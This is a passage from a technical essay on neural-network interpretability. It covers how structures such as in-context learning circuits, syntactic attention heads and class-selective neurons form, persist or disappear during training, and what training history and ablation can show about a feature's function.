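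| Absorption | A general feature narrows or dies | Probe for the property; several dictionary sizes |
| Wide checkpoint gaps | Brief structure never existed; gradual change is sudden | Intermediate checkpoints |

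## Structures that form and later disappear

Networks can lose real structures during training, although measuring tools can also make a feature seem to disappear when the network still has it. The network that learned modular addition first memorised its training pairs, and weight decay later removed the memorised solution. Some small transformers lose a more flexible ability, and researchers have traced the loss to a change in particular attention heads. An attention module contains several heads, each of which selects information to move from one token position to another.

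### The loss of in-context learning

In-context learning means using examples in the input to do a task, without changing the weights. If a prompt labels some film reviews "foo" and others "bar", a language model can often label the next review correctly, even though nobody trained it to use those words this way.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning with images of handwritten characters. Their standard network had 12 layers and learned 1,600 characters, with 20 images of each. Each input contained eight labelled images and a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store each character's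 label in its weights.

The researchers tested which strategy the network was using by giving it inputs with two characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random. Memorised labels don't help on this test, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose far above chance and later fell again, while the training loss kept decreasing. Someone following only the loss would not have noticed that the network was losing an ability. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy reached its peak, so in-context learning looked permanent.

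Deeper networks lost in-context learning at about the same rate. The ability also disappeared when the researchers replaced the images with token vectors from Llama, a family of language models. The decline was slower when there were more characters to learn, and also when some characters were moderately more common than others. When a few characters were extremely common, in-context learning never appeared.

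L2 regularisation, which favours small weights as weight decay does, had a stronger effect. At moderate strengths, it seemed to stop in-context learning from declining for as long as the researchers trained the network, and memorisation faded instead. They infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorisation does. At higher strengths, the network again lost in-context learning, but without learning the labels.

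In-context learning still faded when weight decay applied only to the attention layers, but it faded less when weight decay applied only to the MLPs or to the layers that process the images. Since earlier work suggests that MLPs store memorised information, Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning and memorisation compete for space in the residual stream. Wider networks, which have more space, also kept in-context learning for longer. Extra width did not consistently help on data that required in-context learning, so its benefit probably came from reduced competition.

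### The strategy that takes over

Two years later, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a network small enough to analyse in detail. It had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Each input contained two labelled images and a third to classify, drawn from 12,800 characters.

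They found that the network's final strategy combines memory and context, rather than simply relying on memorised labels. The network's weights store which label belongs to each character, but the network can produce that label only if it appears somewhere in the input. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning, or CIWL. The following inputs distinguish it from in-context learning. Suppose character A always has label 24 in training, B always has label 25, and the network has to classify a new image of A.

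| Input | Labelled images | Answer by in-context learning | Answer by CIWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A–24, B–25 | 24 | 24 |
| New labels | A–0, B–1 | 0 | A guess |
| Character missing | C–24, D–31 | A guess | 24 |
| Labels swapped | A–25, B–24 | 25 | 24 |

In-context learning dominated early. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training inputs, while the network's answers on swapped labels shifted from the in-context answer to the memorised one. At the end of training, the network chose the correct label of the two 98.7% of the time when the character itself was missing. When the correct label was also missing, accuracy was only 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all 12,800 labels.

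### Induction heads with a new input

In-context learning in this network depends on a two-part circuit that also occurs in language models. A previous-token head in layer 1 copies information from each position to the next. An induction head in layer 2 then attends to a position whose previous token matches the current token, and copies the information there. In the character task, the previous-token head writes information about each labelled image into the position of its label. The induction head compares the new image with that information, attends to the label next to the matching image, and copies it to the output. Without the previous-token head, the induction head could attend to labels but could not match them to their images.

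When the strategy changed, the induction heads in layer 2 stayed almost the same, but the heads in layer 1 switched from attending to the previous position to attending to their own. Singh and colleagues believe that layer 1 then turns each label into a typical representation of the character it usually goes with. Layer 2 can still compare the new image with these representations, but the answer now comes from memory. The researchers could not verify this detail directly.

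They tested which layer caused the change by combining weights from different checkpoints. When they gave every checkpoint layer 2 and the output weights from the end of training, in-context learning still rose and fell almost exactly as before, apart from a flat period at the start. When they froze layer 1 and the input weights at a given checkpoint and took the rest from later checkpoints, the network's behaviour hardly changed after that point. The loss of in-context learning therefore came from layer 1.

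An ablation shows that the lost circuit was a transient structure that the network had used, rather than a tool artefact. Three heads in layer 1 supplied the information about previous tokens, and removing them from checkpoints near the peak of in-context learning reduced accuracy on the new-label test to chance.

It wasn't left over from initialisation either. The researchers retrained the network from the same starting weights with those three heads switched off throughout, and in-context learning still emerged, only slightly later. Other parts of the network must have taken over the heads' role.

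### Help from the eventual winner

In-context learning, the transient strategy, formed before CIWL but was not necessary for it. When Singh and colleagues prevented layer 1 from attending to previous tokens, in-context learning never formed, but CIWL developed at almost the usual pace.

CIWL, the strategy that later replaced in-context learning, also helped it form. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network was stuck for a long time. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it fixed layer 2 and output weights from a network that had ended up with CIWL. A circuit of several parts is hard to learn because no single part helps much until the others work. With layer 2 already supplied by CIWL, the network mainly had to learn layer 1.

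Those weights came from a run that had earlier used in-context learning, so they might have retained something from it. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the experiment with weights from a run on data that only CIWL could solve. Weights taken between about 10 million and 32 million inputs made in-context learning possible, while earlier and later ones did not. By the later checkpoints, layer 2 had probably become too specialised.

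Timing also matters in ordinary training. When the researchers switched an early checkpoint of the CIWL-only run to the standard data, in-context learning appeared for a while and then faded. When they switched a late checkpoint, with CIWL fully formed, in-context learning did not appear. The two strategies thus cooperate through layer 2 and compete for layer 1, a combination the paper calls "coopetition".

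A small mathematical model reproduces this pattern. It learns four vectors, with $a$ standing for the part of layer 1 that in-context learning needs, $d$ for the part that CIWL needs, and $b$ and $c$ for what they share. Stars mark the correct values:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\|a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\big)\,\|d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

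The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are right. The two errors are multiplied together, so learning either strategy reduces the loss. The constant $\mu$ is an error that in-context learning cannot remove, and the last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$.

Suppose that $b$ and $c$ are already correct, that each missing strategy has an error of 1, and that $\mu = 0.1$. With neither strategy, the loss is 1.1 × 1 = 1.1. In-context learning alone reduces it to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and CIWL alone reduces it to 1.1 × 0 = 0. In the simulation, $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ has 20, so CIWL develops more slowly. In-context learning therefore develops first and removes most of the loss. As $d$ gradually improves, the penalty pushes $a$ back to zero.

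If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy stays. This suggested that in-context learning would persist if it were as accurate as CIWL. Its remaining error probably arose because the network had to match two different images of the same character. When the researchers used the same image in both places, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network like those in the 2023 study, although in-context learning fades so slowly in that network that even the comparison run had not lost it completely.

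A structure that disappears can later return. When Singh and colleagues added MLPs and reduced the number of images per character to five, in-context learning faded and then returned. If training had stopped between the two, an analyst would have called the circuit transient.

Neither study tested a large language model. The 2023 study notes that ordinary language has a huge number of distinct words and a few very common ones, both of which delayed the loss of in-context learning in its experiments. In a language model, in-context learning could therefore decline much later, or never. The 2025 study cites work by Yin and Steinhardt, also from 2025, that found signs in larger language models that earlier strategies influence later ones. This supports part of the account but does not show that those models lose in-context learning.

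### Syntactic attention in BERT

In the character task, researchers could block a strategy and see what the network learned without it. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did the same for a structure in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, one head may link a noun to its adjective, and another a verb to its object. The researchers call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

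To measure it, they chose the best head for each kind of relation and calculated how often its strongest attention connected the correct pair of words. The score jumped during a short period of training and then levelled off. Just afterwards, the model improved sharply on BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". Both changes happened during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

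This order suggests that the structure makes the grammatical ability possible, but both could have a common cause. Across 25 separately trained BERT models, those with more of the structure were no better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

The sum covers pairs of grammatically related words, and $\gamma$ measures the strongest attention between them in any head. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs per setting.

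| Syntactic attention structure | Loss, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP accuracy, 100,000 steps | BLiMP accuracy, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training worsened both the loss and the grammar score, and the sudden improvement in grammar did not occur. At 300,000 steps, the average grammar scores of the ordinary and suppressed models each have a standard error of about 0.05, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. Promoting the structure left the grammar score about the same but made the model much worse at predicting words.

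Brief suppression made the model slightly better at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was no longer significant at 300,000. Longer suppression had lasting effects. With the structure blocked, the loss began to fall steeply at around step 6,000, apparently because the model was learning to use more distant words. When the researchers removed the penalty well before this point, the syntactic structure formed as usual or even faster, but when they removed it afterwards, the structure never made its usual jump. Removing the penalty during the transition produced the worst models.

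Observing ordinary training could not have revealed the alternative strategy, because the syntactic structure normally forms before the strategy can develop fully. Ablating the finished model could not have revealed it either. Chen and colleagues also note that a network can fail after an ablation simply because its other parts have adapted to the one removed. The two-layer network in the character task is an example. Removing layer 1's contribution to how layer 2 finds labels at the end of training reduced CIWL accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%. Yet a one-layer network learned CIWL just as well from scratch, so the task itself doesn't require a contribution from another layer.

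Suppressing a structure during training gives the network time to find another solution. BERT had 300,000 steps to do so and still did worse on grammar, which is good evidence that the structure, or something closely tied to it, helps grammatical ability form. However, the penalty may have had side effects, because it discourages strong attention between related words in every head, including heads that don't specialise in grammar. The researchers also changed the time at which the structure appeared, and the improvement in grammar still followed it, which supports their account.

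Syntactic attention structure does not disappear in ordinary training. But the experiment does not show whether the model still needs it at the end, because the researchers suppressed it only from the start of training, not after grammar had formed. Chen and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers by Ranadive and colleagues, in which neurons that respond to a single class were necessary only early in training. Such neurons seem to be vestigial in the finished classifier.

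### Changing heads and a stable algorithm in Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models through training on about 300 billion tokens. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that retained at least 80% of the model's performance. To check a circuit, they ran the model on a normal sentence while giving every connection outside the circuit the activations from a sentence with a different answer. If the model still answered correctly, the circuit could produce most of the model's performance on its own.

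In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. This agrees with earlier work, which found that they form between 2 and 5 billion tokens in models of all sizes. The early timing also supports the idea that the heads exist long before many of the specialised induction features that Ge and colleagues found.

In one task, which Ge and colleagues also used, the model must supply the name "Mary" at the end of a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and then says that John gives her a drink. Pythia-160M solves this in three stages. Induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Other heads use this information to turn attention away from "John", so that name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads also make the repeated name less likely.

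The heads that perform these roles change during training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, or roughly step 14,000. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that role just as a head in layer 11 took on more of it. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same despite these changes.

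To test whether the algorithm had survived, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each stage relied on the expected heads. For example, they removed the effect of the attention-redirecting heads on the name movers and compared the damage with that from removing everything that could influence the name movers. If the first reduces performance by 6 units and the second by 10, the expected heads account for 60%. The shares stayed fairly stable from when the circuit formed until the end of training, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. Models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, though most also used a kind of head that the smallest did not.

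The researchers chose the heads afresh at each checkpoint by role, so the result is less sensitive to heads swapping roles. This is appropriate for a test of the algorithm, but the share could stay stable even if the set of heads changed. With a share of 60%, other mechanisms may also contribute, and these could change without affecting the figure much.

Circuit membership was generally more stable in larger models, but the membership of the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" still changed considerably late in training. The tasks were all simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder ones may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

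The researchers tested how well the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models performed, but did not trace their circuits because that required too much computation. Models of every size tested generally kept an ability once they had learned it. Completing the sentence about John and Mary requires using information from the context, so these models showed no loss of at least that simple ability over 300 billion tokens of training.

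Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that even high-level findings can depend on the random seed. They also cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which the loss curve was smooth even though the model gained particular skills suddenly. The researchers could see these gains only when they separated the loss by type of example. A larger model could likewise gain or lose a skill without an obvious change in its overall loss.

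### Components, directions and computations

Whether a structure has disappeared depends on what the analyst tracks. In the character task, an analyst who tracked the induction heads in layer 2 would conclude that the circuit persisted, even though in-context learning had gone. Pythia-160M kept using the same algorithm, but an analyst who tracked head 6 in layer 4 would conclude that the name-moving circuit had disappeared.

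| | Character task | Name task in Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Component tracked | Induction heads in layer 2: still present | Head 6 in layer 4: no longer a name mover |
| Computation tracked | In-context learning: gone | Copying the name that occurs once: still present |

The same problem affects directions. Stecher and colleagues found features that keep their activity while changing direction. A probe fixed to the early direction would probably register these features as lost, whereas a comparison of the text that activates them would not. A claim that something is transient should therefore specify what disappears, since a head can stop performing a role that the network as a whole continues to perform.

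Swapping weights between checkpoints, as in the character task, is one of the more direct ways to test whether a computation has persisted. If later weights work in an earlier network, they must still be compatible with the rest of it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the swapped weights and the rest of the network may have moved to new directions together during training. The network would then still perform the same computation, even though parts from different checkpoints were no longer compatible.

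## What training history can show about a feature's function

Even a complete record of when a structure formed, changed or disappeared wouldn't settle what it does in the finished network, but Naomi Saphra argues that researchers still need one. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, criticises interpretability methods for looking only at a network's final state, which she compares to explaining animals without evolution.

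### Saphra's argument

When researchers find an orderly pattern in a finished network, such as attention that follows grammar, they tend to explain it by a purpose it could serve. But the network may not use the pattern. The essay compares such explanations to just-so stories, like the tale of how the leopard got its spots.

Saphra's second premise is that interventions such as ablation only partly solve this problem. They typically make small changes to individual units and measure particular behaviours, so they can miss interactions. They also put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so it may behave erratically whether or not the altered part was important.

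Her third premise is that the parts of a finished network can have different origins. Some may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. Others may have been needed for something that came later, as light-sensing cells had to exist before a complex eye could develop. A structure may also have weakened because it competed with another, or it may be a side effect of training that never had a function. She adds that vestigial parts are likely because early and late training differ so much. Language models, for example, shift from word statistics to linguistic patterns.

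She concludes that researchers should repeat any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints and ask whether their explanation still makes sense. But she concedes that "Causal claims require interventions!" Biologists studying antibiotic resistance, for example, have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. She also accepts that some claims don't require training history, such as the claim that a neuron is active when the input has a certain property.

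These premises show that a finished network could contain leftovers, but not how common they are. The second premise also counts against ablating early checkpoints, since they can behave just as erratically. Saphra's own example is more about the training process than the function of a part. Her co-authors had found that text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently. One cluster might have been just an earlier stage of the other. Checkpoints were needed to show that models at the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

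### The 2026 restatement and its critics

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Saphra co-authored, restates the argument. It accepts that asking why a model gave a certain output is useful, for instance to a company that has to vouch for a product. But it argues that a science of AI should also explain why the model developed that behaviour, because an account of the training process can apply to every model the process produces. The paper proposes three signs of progress: predicting a model's properties from its training setup, correcting a run while it is under way, and designing training to produce chosen properties.

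Because this aim is broader than working out what one feature does in one network, the objections that Biderman and colleagues answer are also broad. Some researchers think it is enough to experiment and fix problems later as long as systems keep improving, or that neural networks are too complex for theory. Others would leave the research to AI systems, or give priority to safety measures that work now. A researcher could hold any of these views and still accept that a feature's training history is evidence about its function.

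Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closer to disagreeing, because they define mechanistic interpretability as giving falsifiable explanations of a model in terms of its real causal mechanisms. On a strict reading, such an explanation could be complete without mentioning training. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that most researchers want to know how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. Both questions are legitimate, but they need separate answers.

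### Two meanings of function

Biologists have long treated how a behaviour develops, what mechanism produces it and what function it has as separate questions. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts a version of this scheme by the zoologist Niko Tinbergen. The word "function" also has two meanings. Someone who says that the heart's function is to pump blood may mean that animals have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors survive, or that the heart's pumping explains how blood circulates now.

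Larry Wright defended a version of the first meaning in 1973, arguing that a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. This can sound as if an effect caused its own cause. *The Strangeness of Functions* discusses one solution, which is to define functions as selected effects, so that the effects of past hearts explain why present hearts exist. In a network, what a circuit did at step 5,000 could similarly help explain why it is still there at step 143,000.

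Ruth Millikan's 1984 definition of a "proper function" is stricter. As she explains in *Biofunctions*, the part must be a copy of earlier parts, and its lineage must have survived competition with alternatives because of a particular effect. That effect is the part's proper function even if this copy can't produce it, so a deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defends the second meaning. He holds that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the larger system, and that this function doesn't explain why the part is there. He imagines a stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed. Local people have used the stone's shadow to tell the time for centuries. The stone now functions as a sundial, although nobody put it there for that purpose.

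Millikan considers both notions useful, but points out that a function in Cummins's sense depends on which ability the analyst wants to explain, and under what conditions. An analyst could explain a washing machine's ability to clean clothes or its ability to rattle the dishes in the cupboard. Ablation results also depend on the analyst's choices, because ablation measures a feature's contribution to a chosen output on a chosen set of text. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that the main aim is to explain how a system works now, but says he goes too far in denying that a part's origins have any bearing on its function.

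A part can also be useful now without having arisen for that use. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this point in 1979 with the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice. Spandrels are the tapering spaces that necessarily form between rounded arches when they support a dome. The mosaics at St Mark's fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect planned the spaces for them. The latent for "papers" in an untrained Pythia model is probably a similar by-product. It would gain a present function if a later layer learned to use it.

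| | Contributes to the output now | No detectable contribution now |
|---|---|---|
| Training built it for an effect it had | Learned feature | Vestigial feature |
| It arose as a by-product | Spandrel put to use | Unused spandrel |

An ablation at the final checkpoint can help to choose the column, but only history can help to choose the row.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

Whether training can give a part a function in the historical sense depends on how closely gradient descent resembles selection. Mathematically the two can be very close. The first equation below gives the change in a network's weights $\theta$ for a loss $L$. The second, by the biologist Russell Lande, gives the change in a population's average traits $\bar z$ in terms of its average fitness $\bar W$:

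$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla L, \qquad \Delta\bar z = G\,\nabla \ln \bar W$$

*Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that Lande's equation is a form of gradient ascent. The matrix $G$, which measures the heritable variation in each trait, sets the step size in a population, as the learning rate $\eta$ does in training. If the members of a population don't differ in a trait, selection can't change it, however useful the change would be. Gradient descent needs no such variation and works on a single network.

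*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the crucial difference between evolution and training is that mutations are random, while training adjusts weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This difference may matter less than it seems. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows that randomly mutating a network's weights, and accepting or rejecting each mutation according to its effect on the loss, approaches noisy gradient descent as the mutations become very small. The correspondence breaks down with larger mutations.

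Training may not satisfy Millikan's definition, because a network in training doesn't leave copies that compete with one another. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) says it is unclear whether language models undergo the right kind of selection, but that learning is enough on some prominent theories. One of these is Nicholas Shea's, which, according to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), allows three processes to stabilise a behaviour in the relevant way: natural selection, contributing to a system's persistence, and learning from feedback. Gradient descent fits the third quite well.

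Even so, a gradient shows only whether slightly more of something would have helped at that moment, with everything else unchanged. It doesn't show that the network needed it. Suppose two parts have strengths $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0, and the loss is

$$L = (1-a-b)^2$$

Both parts have the same gradient, so both grow to 0.5 and the loss falls to 0. Training increases $a$ because this reduces the loss, and the finished network relies on $a$, since removing it raises the loss to 0.25. But if $a$ had been fixed at 0 throughout training, $b$ would have grown to 1 and the loss would still have reached 0.

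### Identical weights with different pasts

A thought experiment illustrates the strongest limit on what training history can show. Suppose network A gets its weights from 143,000 steps of training, and a random-number generator happens to produce the same weights for network B. Under the same conditions, the two networks give the same output for every input and respond the same way to every ablation.

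*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts a version of this case, Donald Davidson's Swampman. Swampman is a molecule-by-molecule duplicate of a person that comes into being by chance and has no evolutionary history. On a strictly historical account, Swampman's heart has no function, and neither does any circuit in network B. In Cummins's sense, though, each part of B has the same function as its counterpart in A.

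The network's current weights and input alone determine how a feature contributes to the output. The feature's training history can only be evidence about that contribution, just as a repair record is evidence about a car's condition.

By the same argument, A and B will change in the same way if they go through the same further training. Many training algorithms complicate this by storing averages of past gradients, which can affect the next steps but aren't part of the weights. However, these averages are part of the training setup's current state, and a developer could copy them along with the weights.

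Evidence from training history is still valuable because nobody can run every test on a large network. A dictionary of 262,144 latents, the size Heap and colleagues used for Pythia-6.9B, has about 34 billion pairs, and an analyst looking for joint effects can ablate only a tiny fraction of them. A pair in which one feature took over from the other during training is a much better choice to test than a random pair.

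Training history can also help researchers choose between explanations of a feature. In some language models, words that are close in a sentence's grammatical structure have similar representations. The similarity could mean that the model uses grammar, or only that words such as "football" and "match" often occur together. Saphra favours the grammatical explanation for some models because they learn local relations first, then learn longer ones more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases. This order of learning is what one would expect if she is right, though it doesn't prove her explanation.

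The third use is to anticipate what further training may do. Biderman and colleagues report that a model's intermediate checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what it will have memorised by the end of training. However, they judged their method too weak to forecast which specific passages a large model would memorise.

### When a structure and an ability appear together

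If a structure produces an ability, the two should arise at about the same time. Saphra gave this reason to Quanta Magazine for studying checkpoints as well as ablating finished models. Checkpoints can prove the prediction wrong, because a structure that forms long after the ability can't be what first produced it.

Passing the test is weaker evidence, because many things happen at once during training. Suppose 200 candidate features form over a run, one of them produces an ability, and 20 of them, including the right one, form between the same two checkpoints as the ability. The timing rules out 180 features, but each of the remaining 20 has only a one in 20 chance of being the cause. All 20 may have formed because of something else, such as a change in the learning rate.

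Saphra suggests comparing training runs. If runs with more of a structure also show more of a behaviour, with everything else the same, the two are probably linked. But a missing correlation doesn't show that they are unlinked. Across 25 BERT models, those with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar, yet models did worse at grammar when Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention during training. All 25 models may already have had enough of it that more would not have helped.

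Biderman and colleagues regard induction heads as the success story of this approach. An earlier study found that these heads form as in-context learning improves. Later work examined the link at other stages of training and in other settings, and found limits to it. Language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it. In Singh and colleagues' small network, in-context learning emerged even without the previous-token heads that normally support it, so a component that produces an ability in an ordinary training run may not be the only one that can.

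### When a structure persists

Weight decay gives some reason to think that a lasting structure is in use. Suppose it shrinks every weight by one part in 10,000 at each step. A weight with no effect on the loss has no gradient to restore it, so it falls to about 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps and to almost nothing after 100,000. A structure that keeps its strength for that long is probably still reducing the loss. Stecher and colleagues' results for persistent features in Pythia-410M fit this expectation.

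But weight decay can also be too weak to remove something in the time available, and a structure can survive because it shares weights with something useful. The best-known example of apparent leftovers is the class-selective neuron in image classifiers. Researchers measure selectivity with the index

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\mathrm{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\mathrm{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a neuron's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\mathrm{rest}}$ its average for the others. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5.

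In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained ten ResNet-50 networks for 90 epochs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Class selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. In the early and middle layers it then fell within a few epochs, but not to zero. Ablating the most selective neurons in those layers reduced accuracy more in the early epochs than later, although the trend was less clear in one of the three groups of layers. In the last group, selectivity stayed high and the selective neurons remained important.

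Ranadive and colleagues call the remaining selectivity in the early and middle layers a vestige of early training. In the finished network, ablating the selective neurons did less damage than ablating random neurons, but this doesn't quite show that they are vestigial in the sense of having no detectable effect. Random ablations were also more harmful in the early epochs, so the selective neurons were never the most important ones in those layers. Because the results are averages over groups of neurons whose members may change during training, they don't show that a particular neuron was useful and then stopped being useful.

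Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether selective neurons are necessary by adding a term to the training loss that penalises selectivity. In ResNet18, this raised test accuracy by more than 2%. In ResNet20, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. They also checked that selectivity hadn't merely shifted from single neurons to combinations of neurons.

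Selective neurons damaged performance in some networks but not in others. When Ranadive and colleagues used a penalty to suppress selectivity from epoch 5 onwards, accuracy was almost as good as without the penalty, but no better, so the selective neurons left over from early training were apparently not reducing accuracy. Biderman and colleagues therefore go further than the results when they write that selective neurons damage performance and that Ranadive and colleagues explained this by showing that the neurons are left over from early training.

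### When a structure disappears

A finished network can't use a structure that is absent from its final checkpoint. An analyst who cares only about present function can therefore ignore the structure, once it is clear that the measuring tool hasn't missed it. Its absence doesn't show that it never mattered, because the network might not have reached its present state without it.

Ranadive and colleagues tested whether the brief peak in class selectivity during the first epoch helps training. They penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different points in training. Networks given a strong penalty from the start did significantly worse on both training and test images, while those given the same penalty from epoch 1 or later did about as well as usual. When the researchers lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, the networks recovered slowly, over more than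 20 epochs. The early peak therefore seems to help training. The researchers suspect that the early layers pass crude guesses about the class almost directly to the later ones, which gives the network a simple first solution.

Alternatively, a strong penalty may harm an untrained network in other ways. Early on, the penalised networks chose some classes too often, and so did networks with a penalty that promoted selectivity. A weak penalty from the start made little difference. This may also be why Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity throughout training without harm, although they used other networks and smaller datasets.

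In Singh and colleagues' character task, by contrast, the final strategy clearly didn't need the transient structure, since the strategy developed almost as fast when they blocked in-context learning. The two disappearances look much the same, and only the altered training runs show that the network may have needed the first structure and could do without the second.

### When a structure is there from the start

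Since random networks can yield convincing features, finding a feature at step 0 is a good reason not to credit training with creating it. The problem extends beyond SAEs. Biderman and colleagues note that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, also look plausible for untrained networks.

Even if a feature was present before training, training may have given it its present function, because later layers must at some point have learned to use it. This applies to the persistent features that Stecher and colleagues found at step 0, when the network could not yet predict text.

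A feature that is present at the start can also influence what a network learns. Saphra cites a study in which Lovering and colleagues measured how easily they could extract a feature before fine-tuning. Combined with an analysis of the fine-tuning data, this measurement revealed more about the final model's performance than probing that model did. To test whether a starting feature matters in this way, a researcher could remove it from the initial weights and train again. If the feature reappears, training can build it even when it is absent at the start.

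### How ablation can mislead

All four inferences need support from interventions, but one problem with ablation is that other parts of the network may take over the role of the part removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer in the language model Chinchilla 7B makes another attention layer increase its effect. Researchers who had seen backup heads in an earlier model suspected that dropout, which trains a network to cope without random units, had caused them. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still developed the same behaviour.

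A feature's function can look unimportant under ablation because the network has a substitute. Cummins makes a similar point about organs. The left kidney's function is to remove waste from the blood, but a person can normally live without it because the right kidney does the same. Ablation on its own mainly tests whether the network needs a feature, not whether it uses it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether the other parts react to the damage at all. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Each way of ablating such a neuron replaces its activation with some value $v$, which the researchers convert into a dose:

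$$\lambda = \frac{2(v-m)}{a(x)-a(x')}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the neuron's normal activation on the statement, $a(x')$ is its activation on the opposite statement, and $m$ is the midpoint between them. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference in activation between true and false statements, and −1 reverses that difference.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that $m$ is 3. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −1.5, which indicates "false" more strongly than the false statement does, rather than just removing the neuron's information. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 4, setting it to that average gives a dose of 0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place. Both are standard ablations, but an analyst might report very different effects from them.

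Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later parts of the network contribute to the verdict at each dose. Within the normal range, a straight line fitted well:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what part $r$ contributes when the neuron carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it depends on the neuron. If these are 0.5 and −1, the part contributes −0.5 to the correct verdict in the intact network and +0.5 once the dose reaches 0. The part follows the same rule throughout, though it can look as if it starts compensating only after the damage. The researchers call such a part a counterweight. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 depended reliably on the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights.

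The proportion may not hold elsewhere, because they selected parts that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They also fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checked it at 0.5 and −0.5. They acknowledge that this shows a smooth response but doesn't rule out smooth curves other than a straight line. If they are right, an ablation with a small effect doesn't always underestimate a part. If a neuron adds 10 to the correct answer's score and a counterweight subtracts 4 in response, ablating the neuron lowers the score by 6. That correctly measures how much the network loses without the neuron, but not the 10 that the neuron contributes.

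Joint effects cause the other main difficulty. The table below shows the rises in loss when two parts either do the same job or have to work together.

| Ablation | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0 | 1 |
| Remove B | 0 | 1 |
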